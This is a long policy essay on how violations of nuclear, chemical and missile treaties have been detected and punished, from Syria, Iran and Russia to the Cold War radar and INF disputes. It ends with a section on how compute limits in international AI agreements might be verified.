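The Israeli attack on the building at Dair Alzour makes a better case for force. Israel first asked the United States to carry it out. President George W. Bush wrote in his memoirs that he refused because American intelligence, though confident that the building was a reactor, had low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme. He suggested exposing the reactor and demanding that Syria dismantle it. Ehud Olmert, the Israeli prime minister, ordered the attack instead. Israel did not publicly acknowledge it until 2018, and its silence made it easier for Syria not to retaliate.

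Inspections in 2026 showed that Israel had been right about the reactor, and nobody has produced evidence that Syria tried to build another. But the IAEA learned of the site only after the bombing, and Syria cleared it before inspectors arrived. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's head, complained in 2008 that using force first undermined verification.

### Missile strikes on Syria, 2017 and 2018

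The strikes that followed Syria's chemical attacks were instead meant to punish the government and deter it from using such weapons again. The countries that launched the strikes did not claim that they would disarm Syria.

On 7 April 2017 the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at Shayrat, the airbase from which it said the Khan Shaykhun attack had come. UN investigators did not blame the Syrian government for the attack until October. Syrian aircraft were flying from Shayrat again almost immediately after the strike. The OPCW later found that the Syrian air force had used chlorine at Saraqib and Douma within a year of the strike.

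On 14 April 2018, after the Douma attack, the United States, Britain and France fired 105 missiles at three sites that they linked to chemical weapons. The OPCW team that would investigate Douma was then arriving in Syria. One target was a research centre at Barzah, in Damascus, where OPCW inspectors had found no breach the previous November. A Russian draft resolution condemning the strikes won only three votes in the Security Council.

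In 2019 the United States accused Syria of another chlorine attack, in Latakia province that May, but did not strike again. Still, every attack that investigators have attributed to the government after Khan Shaykhun involved chlorine, not sarin. The threat of more missile strikes may have deterred Syria from using sarin, though not from using chlorine, which is less deadly.

Later evidence indicated that the attackers were right about who was responsible in both cases. But they had acted on their own intelligence, which other governments had no independent way to check at the time.

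### The attack on Iran in June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, the day after the Board's finding of non-compliance. The National's *IAEA warns of radiation* (2026) reports that Iran accused the Board of giving Israel a green light. The finding was probably more a convenience for Israel than the cause of the attack, since Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said he had ordered preparations in November 2024.

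American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet in Oman on 15 June. They had held five rounds of talks but still disagreed over whether Iran could enrich uranium at all, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran’s Nuclear Program After the Strikes*. President Trump's 60-day deadline for Iran to reach a deal had just passed.

The Arms Control Association estimated that Iran's breakout time was down to days, but that building a bomb would have taken months more. American intelligence had judged in March 2025 that Iran was not building one, and Netanyahu said when he announced the attack that Iran would need anywhere from months to a year. Grossi said on 17 June that the IAEA had no proof of a systematic effort to make a weapon, according to the association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*.

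Israel could damage Natanz, where Iran had 102 of its 126 cascades, the linked groups of centrifuges that enrich uranium in stages. It had no bomb that could destroy Fordow, which lies under a mountain. In the last quarter before the war, Fordow had produced 166 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, compared with 19 kilograms at the Natanz pilot plant. On 22 June, Iranian time, the United States dropped twelve of its largest conventional bombs on Fordow and also struck Natanz and Isfahan. Israel also killed at least 14 nuclear scientists.

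The table combines the IAEA's reports with assessments by the Arms Control Association and others. It includes the attacks of 2026, described below.

| Site | What it did | Attacked | What outsiders know of its condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz | Most of Iran's centrifuges; some enrichment to 60 per cent | June 2025, March 2026 | Pilot plant and power supply destroyed; underground halls probably badly damaged |
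| Fordow | Most of the enrichment to 60 per cent | June 2025 | Centrifuges very probably wrecked; no inspector has seen inside |
| Isfahan, surface plants | Turned uranium into gas for centrifuges; a metal line, never used | June 2025 | Main conversion plants destroyed |
| Isfahan, tunnels | Stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent | June 2025, entrances only | Storage area too deep for any American bomb |
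| Isfahan, fourth enrichment plant | Declared on 12 June 2025 | Yes, according to Iran | Exact location unknown |
| Khondab | Unfinished reactor and a heavy-water plant | June 2025, March 2026 | Reactor damaged; heavy-water plant out of operation |
| Bushehr | Power reactor | Site hit in March 2026 | Reactor undamaged; a structure 350 metres away destroyed |

### How far the strikes set Iran back

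Trump said the attack had "obliterated" the programme. According to CNN, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, first estimated that it had set the programme back by months. A later American assessment put the delay at one to two years, and Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, said Iran would need years to rebuild the three main sites. Iran admitted serious damage.

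These estimates partly measure different things. Rebuilding Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan could well take years, but Iran would not have to rebuild them to make a bomb. Its uranium, enriched to 60 per cent, was already so close to weapons grade that a small plant could finish the enrichment. By the standard formula, enriching enough of it to weapons grade for one bomb takes about 60 separative work units, the usual measure of enrichment effort. A single cascade of 174 IR-6 centrifuges, one of Iran's better models, could probably do that in about four weeks.

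Nobody outside Iran can be sure that it has such a cascade. The IAEA has not been able to visit the workshops that make centrifuges since February 2021, and from then until the war Iran could have built more machines than it installed. The strikes made it harder to find out whether Iran hid a few hundred of them and moved some of the uranium. If it did both, the bombing set Iran back much less than the damage at Natanz suggests. If it did neither, the setback was large.

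### Where the 60 per cent uranium went

When the attack began, nearly all of Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent was in gas form, in canisters about the size of a scuba tank. In May 2025 Iran had warned the agency that it would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear material in an attack, and on 16 June it said it was doing so. Grossi thought these measures probably included moving some of the uranium.

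In March 2026 he said the agency believed slightly more than 200 kilograms were in the tunnels at Isfahan, enough for about five weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran* (2026). Some of the rest may be at Natanz or Fordow, though Iran could have emptied Fordow in the eight days between the first Israeli strikes and the American attack. *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence believed Iran could still reach the Isfahan store through a small opening. Officials were confident they would see anyone trying to move the material.

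American officials considered sending troops to seize Iran's uranium. The troops would have had to dig out tunnels under fire and handle a toxic gas, possibly at several sites. The Arms Control Association pointed out that removing the uranium without the IAEA's involvement would make it harder for the agency to account for Iran's material afterwards.

### Inspectors after the bombing

The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attack started and had withdrawn all its inspectors by the end of June 2025. On 2 July, Iran put into effect a law suspending cooperation until it had guarantees for the safety of its facilities and scientists.

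Some of this damage was reversible. Inspectors returned to Bushehr in late August, and after the Cairo agreement of September they carried out ten inspections and design checks at undamaged facilities. Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the Board passed a resolution demanding a full account of its uranium, but it continued to admit inspectors to undamaged facilities. By 27 February 2026, according to the IAEA, inspectors had visited every undamaged facility at least once since the war, except for a power station in early construction, but they had not visited any of the bombed facilities.

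The second war began the next day, and inspections stopped again. In June the agency made one visit, to Bushehr, and in November it was still inspecting no other site. Murphy reports that the four Western powers then told the Board that continuity of knowledge of the enriched uranium had been lost "for a year and a half". The agency aims to verify highly enriched uranium every month so that it would notice promptly if enough for a bomb went missing.

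Letting inspectors back in would not restore the record. They would have to find the surviving canisters, some perhaps under rubble, and work out whether any missing ones had burst in the bombing or been taken away. Similarly, Iraq could not prove how many weapons it had secretly destroyed in 1991. In Iran, the attackers did much of the destruction, so even an honest government might not be able to give a complete account.

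Iran told the agency about its fourth enrichment plant on 12 June 2025, the day of the Board's finding. Inspectors were due there on 13 June, but the Israeli bombing prevented the visit. In November 2026 the agency said it was "increasingly concerned" about the plant and did not know whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Without the attack, the agency would probably have known where the plant was and what was in it, although the attack did not cause Iran's later refusal to admit anyone.

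### The second war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after a third round of American-Iranian talks. Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating, had said a deal was "within our reach". Iran was offering to pause enrichment, keep no stock of enriched uranium gas and accept monitoring, according to an official familiar with the talks cited in Arms Control Today's *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks*. Trump said he was not happy with the progress. Experts from both sides had planned to meet in Vienna the following week.

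The opening strikes killed many senior officials, including Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader. They did not hit nuclear facilities, but attacks in March damaged the entrances at Natanz and the heavy-water plant at Khondab. The American Nuclear Society's *IAEA provides updates on Iran nuclear facilities* also lists a reported attack on a uranium-processing plant at Ardakan. By 10 March neither country appeared to have struck Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz that may be deeper than Fordow. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* describes it as a possible place for Iran to rebuild its centrifuge programme.

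The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June to end the war, but by September they were again attacking each other's ships and bases. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* reported that American forces had destroyed five Iranian tankers in the week of the referral. On 12 November Trump said the United States did not need a deal, and moved Vice President JD Vance, who had helped negotiate the memorandum, to domestic work (the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026)). In early December the talks were stalled, the two sides were still exchanging occasional strikes, and the United States was blockading Iranian ports, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). The uranium was still unaccounted for, and satellite pictures showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels.

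### The legal dispute

The UN Charter forbids force against another state except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Article 51 allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments also accept that a state may strike first to stop an imminent attack. Preventive force is aimed at a danger that might develop later, and most international lawyers consider it illegal. A finding of non-compliance by the IAEA Board doesn't change this.

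In 2025 Israel argued that a nuclear-armed Iran would threaten its existence and that it had to prevent this while it still could. It also argued that the two countries were already at war, because Iran had fired missiles at Israel in 2024 and supplied weapons to groups that attacked it, so Israel did not need a new attack to justify a new operation. The United States told the Council that it had acted in collective self-defence with Israel.

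The Arms Control Association says the strikes had no legal basis because nobody had shown that Iran had decided to build a bomb. This is right on the usual reading of Article 51, since by Netanyahu's own estimate of months to a year, an attack was not imminent. The argument that Iran and Israel were already at war is stronger, but they had not exchanged direct strikes for months. The stated aim of the 2025 operation was also to eliminate the nuclear programme, which is much broader than stopping attacks already under way.

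Supporters of a looser rule say that waiting for certainty makes no sense when one weapon could kill hundreds of thousands of people and the plants are moving deeper underground. A UN panel set up by Kofi Annan considered this argument in 2004 and concluded that a state with good evidence should take it to the Security Council rather than attack on its own, because "allowing one to so act is to allow all". That answer is less reassuring in a case like Iran's, where two permanent members deny that there is anything to enforce. Permanent members can also block the Council from condemning an attack. The Council condemned Israel in 1981 because Washington agreed to it, but in 2025 the United States was one of the attackers and could have vetoed any condemnation.

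### The IAEA's position

The agency's General Conference declared in 1985 and 1990 that an attack on nuclear facilities "devoted to peaceful purposes" violates the UN Charter, international law and the agency's Statute. Grossi cited these resolutions on the day Israel attacked. Israel can argue that they don't cover Iran's facilities, which it maintains were not peaceful. But the sites bombed in the 2025 war included declared plants under safeguards, and inspectors had reported no diversion from Natanz or Fordow in the period before the war.

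Grossi's objection is broader than the legal one. He told the Board in June 2026 that attacking any nuclear facility anywhere was "taboo", partly for safety reasons (IAEA, 2026). The 2025 strikes caused some local radioactive and chemical contamination but did not raise radiation levels outside the sites. A hit on the working reactor at Bushehr could be far worse. In May 2026, a drone damaged electrical equipment at the Barakah power plant in the United Arab Emirates, which had to switch to diesel generators.

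Iran complained that the agency had not condemned the attackers. Grossi did condemn attacks on nuclear sites, but in general terms and usually without naming the states responsible. He needed to keep working with all of them. Britain, France and Germany, which had sponsored the finding against Iran, said they had taken no part in the 2026 strikes, according to the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and UNSC resolutions in Iran* (2026).

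### Did the attacks on Iran work?

The case for military strikes starts with Iran in June 2025. Despite diplomacy, sanctions and six years of questions from inspectors, Iran was days away from having enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb. After the strikes, its known enrichment plants were out of action. Trump still defends the strikes, saying in November 2026 that "long term, it's the only answer". Iran has not tested a weapon, and Iranian scientists who might want to build one now know how thoroughly Israeli intelligence had penetrated the programme.

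Critics answer that diplomacy had not failed, because the United States was negotiating with Iran before both wars. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, argues that military action cannot permanently eliminate the programme. Ellie Geranmayeh, an Iran specialist at the European Council on Foreign Relations, said that "the capability is largely still there" (Ynet, *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat*). Grossi said in October 2025 that Iran had kept its know-how and could rebuild its centrifuges (The Washington Times, 2025).

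The second war counts against the more optimistic estimates of how far the 2025 attack set back Iran's nuclear programme. Trump claimed that the programme was an urgent threat eight months later, and if he was right, the attack had gained very little time. The war does not prove that the programme had recovered, because the attackers had other aims in 2026, some of them concerning Iran's leadership. It does suggest that a strike of this kind commits the attacker to watching the site indefinitely and perhaps striking again, without the inspectors who used to monitor it.

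It is less certain that the attacks have made Iran want a bomb. American intelligence had judged that Khamenei, who is now dead, was holding back the decision to build one. In July 2025, President Masoud Pezeshkian asked how Iran could know that Israel would not attack again in the middle of talks, and eight months later it did. Khamenei's death and the new attack both strengthen the argument within Iran for a deterrent. But rushing to build a bomb in secret would also be more dangerous for Iran than before, because Israel and the United States have shown that they will attack and can find their targets. No public evidence shows that Iran has decided to build a bomb.

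Iranian advocates of a bomb can also point out that no government has ever struck a nuclear-armed state to enforce the NPT or the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Clinton administration drew up plans to bomb North Korea's plants at Yongbyon in 1994 but did not carry them out, and the United States has not attacked the country since its first nuclear test. Israel, which carried out or took part in four of the attacks described here, never joined the NPT and is widely believed to have nuclear weapons.

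The comparison leaves out the years before a country has a usable weapon, when it is vulnerable to attack. During those years, artillery in range of Seoul and a border with China protected North Korea. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no protection as strong, and Israel or the United States bombed all three before they had a weapon.

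## When the accused state holds a veto

As a permanent member of the Security Council, Russia can veto penalties against itself, while Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Syria needed a permanent member to block penalties for them. The UN Charter requires a Council member that is party to a dispute to abstain from votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes on sanctions or force under Chapter VII. Governments that accuse Russia of using chemical weapons have instead relied on the OPCW, where no state has a veto, and on their own laws.

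### Salisbury

On 4 March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, collapsed with his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. A police officer, Nick Bailey, also fell ill. British scientists identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. Five months before the poisoning, the OPCW had confirmed that Russia had destroyed all the chemical weapons it had declared, about 40,000 tonnes.

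Britain asked the OPCW for a technical assistance visit, in which a government invites experts and agrees with them on their task. The team took blood from all three patients and samples from contaminated places, and sent them to independent laboratories. According to the OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018), the laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical and found almost no impurities in it. This purity suggests a skilled producer, but it also means investigators lacked the kind of impurities that had linked the Khan Shaykhun sarin to Syria's stockpile.

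The OPCW did not assign blame, as DW's *Salisbury attack* noted, because Britain had asked it only to identify the substance. Russia denied responsibility and proposed a joint investigation with Britain, but only six members of the OPCW's Executive Council voted for it. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, then said that a Swiss laboratory had found a different chemical, BZ. The OPCW explained that it had put a BZ ingredient into a control sample to test the laboratories.

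Izumi Nakamitsu reported the result to the Security Council, according to UN News' *Chemical watchdog confirms UK findings on Salisbury nerve agent*, but the Council adopted no resolution. National governments acted faster. Britain expelled 23 Russian diplomats, whom it described as undeclared intelligence officers, and within weeks more than 25 countries had expelled a total of about 150, including 60 expelled by the United States. Russia expelled similar numbers in return. The United States imposed sanctions under a 1991 law on chemical weapons use, and the EU created a sanctions regime for chemical weapons.

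In June 2018 two people in nearby Amesbury fell ill after handling a discarded perfume bottle, and one of them, Dawn Sturgess, died. The chemical was the same one used in Salisbury (OPCW's *Salisbury Incident*). Britain's ambassador to the OPCW, Rampling, said in *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* that a public inquiry had found in December 2025 that Russia was responsible for her death. British prosecutors have charged three Russian intelligence officers, but Russia does not extradite its citizens.

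In November 2019 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention also added Novichok agents to the list of chemicals that states must declare and destroy, and the change took effect on 7 June 2020, according to the Arms Control Association's *Novichok Used in Russia, OPCW Finds* (2020). Russia joined the consensus after proposing additions of its own. Poisoning someone with a Novichok was already illegal, so the change mainly affected stockpiles.

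### Alexei Navalny

On 20 August 2020 Alexei Navalny, Russia's best-known opposition politician, fell ill on a flight from Siberia. His family had him flown to Berlin, where a German military laboratory identified a Novichok. Germany asked the OPCW to collect biomedical samples and restricted the mission to that task. OPCW staff watched hospital workers draw the blood and kept custody of the samples. According to the OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2020), two laboratories found a nerve-agent type of chemical that was not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's list, though its traces resembled two listed groups of Novichoks. The convention's general ban on poisons as weapons still covered it.

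The poisoning had taken place in Russia, so Russia controlled the scene, the early medical samples and any witnesses. Its foreign ministry called the findings a "pre-planned conspiracy scenario" (Sputnik (2020)). In October Russia asked the OPCW to consider sending experts. According to the OPCW's *Case of Mr Alexei Navalny*, Director-General Arias offered to send a team at short notice if Russia met the legal requirements and Navalny consented to the use of his medical file and samples. The two sides exchanged letters until March 2021, but no team went. The EU and Britain sanctioned six Russian officials and a state chemical institute, and the United States followed in 2021. Russia jailed Navalny when he returned in January 2021.

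Alexei Navalny died in an Arctic penal colony in February 2024. Russia said he died of natural causes. Two years later Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that their laboratories had found epibatidine, a toxin from South American frogs, in samples from his body. *Joint Statement by Germany, France, The Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom* (2026), published by the German Federal Foreign Office, argues that Russia had the means, motive and opportunity because Navalny was its prisoner. Russia dismissed the accusation as "absurd insinuations" and argued that epibatidine fell outside the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to Kyiv Post's *'Absurd Insinuations'*.

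The legal objection is weak. Arias told the Executive Council that any toxic chemical used to kill is a chemical weapon, whether it comes from a frog or a laboratory (OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026)). He also said that chemists looking for painkillers had synthesized epibatidine since the 1990s, so the absence of such frogs in Russia proves little. The evidence is weaker than in 2020, when OPCW staff watched the sampling. This time the five governments relied on their own analyses, and Arias spoke of a toxin "reportedly identified".

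On 5 March 2026 the five governments used Article IX of the Convention to ask Russia for an explanation through the Executive Council. Russia replied eight days later (OPCW's *Circulation of the Response by the Russian Federation* (2026)). The same day, the Council decided only to "remain seized of the matter" (OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026)). France sent a further letter in May (OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026)). In July the EU sanctioned six Russians involved in developing epibatidine as a weapon (Eunews' *The EU Council imposes sanctions on six people involved in Navalny's poisoning* (2026)), and Britain sanctioned developers of Novichok and epibatidine (RFE/RL's *Британия ввела санкции против разработчиков "Новичка" и эпибатидина*).

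The accusers could also have requested a challenge inspection, a stronger tool that Russia could not have blocked by itself, but no party had requested one by 2025. Inspectors would have to know which building to search, and if they found nothing, Russia could present the result as proof of its innocence.

### Chemicals on the front line in Ukraine

The Convention lets police use riot control agents such as the tear gas CS but forbids them as a method of warfare. Ukraine accuses Russian forces of dropping grenades of CS and a similar agent, CN, from drones to drive soldiers out of shelters. It had counted more than 12,500 incidents by March 2026 (Permanent Representation of Ukraine to the OPCW, *Statement by the Delegation of Ukraine at the 111th session*, 2026).

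OPCW laboratories have confirmed CS in far fewer cases. In November 2024 they reported it in a grenade from a trench and in the soil beside it (OPCW (2024)). In February 2025 they reported it in grenades from dugouts and in nearby soil and plants (OPCW (2025)). A third report in June, the OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025), covered samples already in Ukraine's custody. According to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*, the laboratories found CS in all three alleged incidents, but the OPCW did not say who had used it.

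In 2024 the United States determined that Russian forces had used CS-type agents and chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, and sanctioned Russian government bodies and companies. The University of Navarra's *The use of Riot Control Agents* adds that a Russian battalion commander claimed in May 2023 to have dropped chemical grenades on Ukrainian troops. The three OPCW reports do not confirm that chloropicrin was used, so this more serious accusation depends on national intelligence.

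On 7 July 2025 Ukraine asked for an independent mechanism to identify those responsible (Permanent Representation of Ukraine to the OPCW (2025)). Russia asked for its own technical visit the same day, and eight months later the OPCW was still discussing the legal and technical details with it. Arias said allegations against both sides were growing. He also told the Executive Council that the 2018 decision authorized his staff to name perpetrators only in Syria, and that member governments would have to decide on any other country case by case.

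Russia rejects any mandate to name the users of chemical weapons, including the one for Syria (TASS's *OPCW has no right to identify users of chemical weapons* (2025)). By September 2026, OPCW experts had visited Ukraine four times, but the OPCW had named no culprit. Russia's ambassador to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, accused the experts of distorting evidence (Balakirev's *В России усомнились в честности экспертов ОЗХО, бравших пробы на Украине* (2026)).

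### Russia's seat on the Executive Council

Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council in November 2023, for the first time in the organisation's history (Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *For the first time, Russia fails to be elected*). It has stood in every election since and won fewer votes each time (Online.ua, *Russia was not re-elected to the OPCW Executive Council*; 112.ua, *Russia has once again failed to secure a seat*; TASS, *Russia unable to regain OPCW Executive Council seat*; Pressorg24, *Россия в четвёртый раз подряд не вошла в Исполнительный совет ОЗХО*).

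| Election | Winners in Russia's regional group | Votes for Russia |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Ukraine 126, Poland 123, Lithuania 76 | 65 |
| November 2024 | Czech Republic 128, North Macedonia 86 | 56 |
| November 2025 | Slovenia 122, Slovakia 107 | 51 |
| November 2026 | Poland 117, Estonia 111 | 46 |

Russia remains a full member of the OPCW, although Wasil's 2024 statement that it had "lost its seat on the OPCW" could suggest otherwise. It lost its Executive Council seat in an election, but it still attends the Council as an observer, speaks there and circulates documents. It also votes in the Conference, a right that Syria lost in 2021. Wasil mentions the lost seat after the American determination about Ukraine, but the election came first.

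Russia's defeats did not require a finding that it had broken the treaty. Britain argued in *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties* that a violator should not help decide how members apply the Convention, but other governments could vote against Russia for any reason, including its invasion of Ukraine.

A formal suspension would be harder. The Executive Council would first have to demand that Russia correct its conduct, by the two-thirds majority that it barely reached against Syria. The Conference would then need two-thirds of those voting to suspend Russia. If the 46 states that backed Russia in November voted against suspension, 92 would have to vote for it. Poland and Estonia both won more votes than that, but a government can prefer Poland to Russia without being willing to declare Russia a violator. Tarabrin complained that a bloc of politically aligned states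 now holds more than a third of the Council's seats (Telyashev (2026), in *Более трети мест в совете ОЗХО заняли страны с единым политическим интересом*). Even if he is right, the bloc could block decisions but would need other members' votes to pass them.

### The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk

The main Cold War arms treaties had no independent inspectorate and no council to hear complaints. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against missiles. To prevent either country from preparing a nationwide defence, it allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. In 1983 American satellites photographed a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing north-east across Soviet territory.

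The Soviet Union said the Krasnoyarsk radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. The United States raised the matter in the treaty's joint commission, where neither side could outvote the other, and publicly accused Moscow of a violation. Moscow replied that American radars in Greenland and Britain also broke the treaty, and in 1985 offered to stop work at Krasnoyarsk if Washington stopped modernising them. Washington refused, and in 1986 it also abandoned the limits of another agreement, SALT II, citing Soviet violations. Iklé, who had asked in 1961 what would follow detection, was then in charge of policy at the Pentagon.

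Mikhail Gorbachev's government let three members of Congress visit the unfinished radar in September 1987 and halted construction the next month. In 1988 the United States said it would sign no new treaty on long-range weapons while the radar stood, and that it might declare a material breach, which would have given it legal grounds to suspend the ABM Treaty. Gorbachev's offer to turn the site into an international space centre did not satisfy the United States. In September 1989, six years after the radar's discovery, the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle it without conditions. In October the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar violated the treaty. The two countries signed the START treaty on long-range weapons in 1991.

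### The missile that ended the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 and inspected each other's sites until 2001. Baker counts the treaty's verification system among the strongest in arms control and says such systems detected an attempt to develop a banned type of missile. But by the time of the dispute that ended the treaty, the inspections had stopped and the United States was relying on its own intelligence.

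In 2013 American officials accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and in 2014 they made the accusation public. Russia said it did not know which missile they meant. In late 2017 the United States identified it as the 9M729. Russia then acknowledged the missile but said its range was at most 480 kilometres. According to American intelligence, Russia had tested it to a longer range from a fixed launcher and to a permitted range from a mobile one, so that the tests would appear to involve two different missiles.

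Russia made counter-accusations, chiefly that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles. The treaty's joint commission met in 2016 and 2017 without resolving the dispute. The United States sanctioned two Russian manufacturers and began research on a missile of its own. In December 2018, with NATO's support, it gave Russia sixty days to comply. In January Russia displayed the missile's launch canister, but this could not establish the missile's range. The United States gave notice of withdrawal, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

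Sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile to a range of more than 500 kilometres, using the same type of launcher as the one in Romania. The test made Russia's complaint look more reasonable than Washington had acknowledged, although the Pentagon said the two installations differed. In 2024 the United States sent a launcher for such missiles to the Philippines. Russia kept the 9M729, and in 2025 Ukraine said that Russia was firing it at Ukrainian targets, at least once over more than 1,200 kilometres, which would mean that Russia's claim about the range was false.

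### Why Moscow gave up the radar and kept the missile

Each violation led to about six years of argument, and the United States used broadly similar tools in both cases. The outcomes differed partly because of the evidence. Anyone could see from a photograph where the radar stood and which way it faced. The dispute over the missile was about how far it had flown in tests, and the United States withheld some of its data to avoid showing Russia how it had collected them. NATO governments eventually accepted the American finding, but Russia could go on denying it at home and abroad.

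Moscow admitted the radar violation in 1989 because the Soviet government had changed. The radar had been just as visible in 1984, when Moscow denied everything. Gorbachev wanted START and better relations with the West, and he could blame his predecessors for the radar, which was unfinished and of limited military use. The missile, by contrast, was finished, and Vladimir Putin had complained since 2007 that the INF Treaty bound Russia while its neighbours built such weapons. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Washington also had little to offer that he wanted more than the missile.

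The United States had more reason to keep the ABM Treaty in the 1980s than to keep the INF Treaty in 2019. By 2019, some American officials wanted to leave the INF Treaty in order to match China's missiles, which it did not limit. Leaving ended Russia's violation only by removing the rule, and it left both countries free to build the missiles the treaty had banned. An American government determined to keep the treaty could have kept bargaining, though nothing in Russia's conduct suggests that it would have given up the missile that violated the treaty.

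Linking one agreement to another also had a drawback for Washington, which wanted START too. Earlier, it had signed and ratified the INF Treaty without waiting for the radar to be dismantled. In February 2021, less than six months after Navalny's poisoning, it extended New START, START's successor, because it valued the limits on Russian weapons.

### What the measures against Russia achieved

Russia lost intelligence officers, money and influence at the OPCW to the penalties over chemical weapons, but it did not admit responsibility, surrender a suspect or correct its declaration. *Russia’s Alleged Use of Chemical Weapon To Murder Alexei Navalny* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours tougher sanctions, blames impunity. The order of events gives this some support, because the 2020 poisoning followed the largest wave of expulsions in decades,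 and the use of tear gas in Ukraine grew after both.

The penalties for the Salisbury attack may still have deterred Russia from another attack in a NATO country. Both attacks on Navalny took place in Russia, where the loss of intelligence officers abroad mattered less, but three poisonings are too few to show whether the penalties made a difference.

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, sanctions over chemical weapons have added little to those Western governments already impose over the war. Russia could also expect little relief if it stopped using tear gas or opened its laboratories, whereas Gorbachev could expect a treaty in return for dismantling the Krasnoyarsk radar.

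## Which of these failures better AI verification would fix

Most proposed international agreements on AI would control compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. It comes mainly from specialised chips, which inspectors can count and only a few factories can make. Checks on those chips might one day give inspectors better evidence than they had in North Korea or Syria. Better evidence would have prevented some of the failures in the weapons cases, but in many of them the facts were already clear.

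### What an agreement might limit

The usual proposal is a ceiling on the computation used in a training run, the long process that produces a new AI model. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals, four of which set such a ceiling, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The lowest is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty. A ceiling only works alongside a ban on undeclared chip clusters, because otherwise a government could train a forbidden model on machines nobody knew about.

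A milder agreement would only require warning. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, without any limit on size.

The two governments have so far agreed to much less. At a summit in September 2026 they decided to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). In November their presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions, but neither side explained how that would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

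### How inspectors could check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts from declarations, as nuclear safeguards do. Owners of large clusters would report their chips and what they used them for. Verifiers would then have to establish that the reported work took place, that it followed the rules, that the known data centres did nothing else, and that there were no hidden ones. A careful violator would cheat where detection was least likely, so if inspectors had a 95 per cent chance of spotting a false report but only a 40 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre, their chance of catching that violator would be about 40 per cent.

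Counting chips needs the least new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that governments could set up a chip registry within a year if they wanted one. Inspectors would visit declared data centres, check a random sample of chips against the registry and install cameras to make sure no chips were removed. The politics look harder. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) rates the feasibility of compulsory hardware inventories as low, because no international body has the power to demand them.

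A registry does not show what the chips are doing. Chips must exchange huge amounts of data to train a large model together, but not to answer written questions. As a simple check, inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips and allow only slow connections between the groups. Scher and Thiergart consider this feasible with existing equipment, but warn that new training methods might get round it and that it could also obstruct permitted work with images or video.

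Hardware-enabled mechanisms would build the check into the chip, or into a secure processor sealed in the same case. They could record the chip's activity, confirm its location by timing its replies to distant servers, or stop it from working without a current licence. The case could destroy the chip if opened. But a government trying to cheat would have the chip and could spend billions of dollars on defeating its protections. Each side would also worry that the other had built in a secret way to control the device.

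Cryptographic methods aim to let a developer show that it followed a rule without revealing its model. In one version, the developer records enough about a training run for verifiers to rerun parts of it in a data centre that both sides trust. They compare the results with the developer's record, and only the outcome of that comparison leaves the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes computing a hash of all data entering or leaving a data centre. A hash is a short code that changes if the data change but does not reveal them. The developer would later have to show that its declared work matched the recorded hashes.

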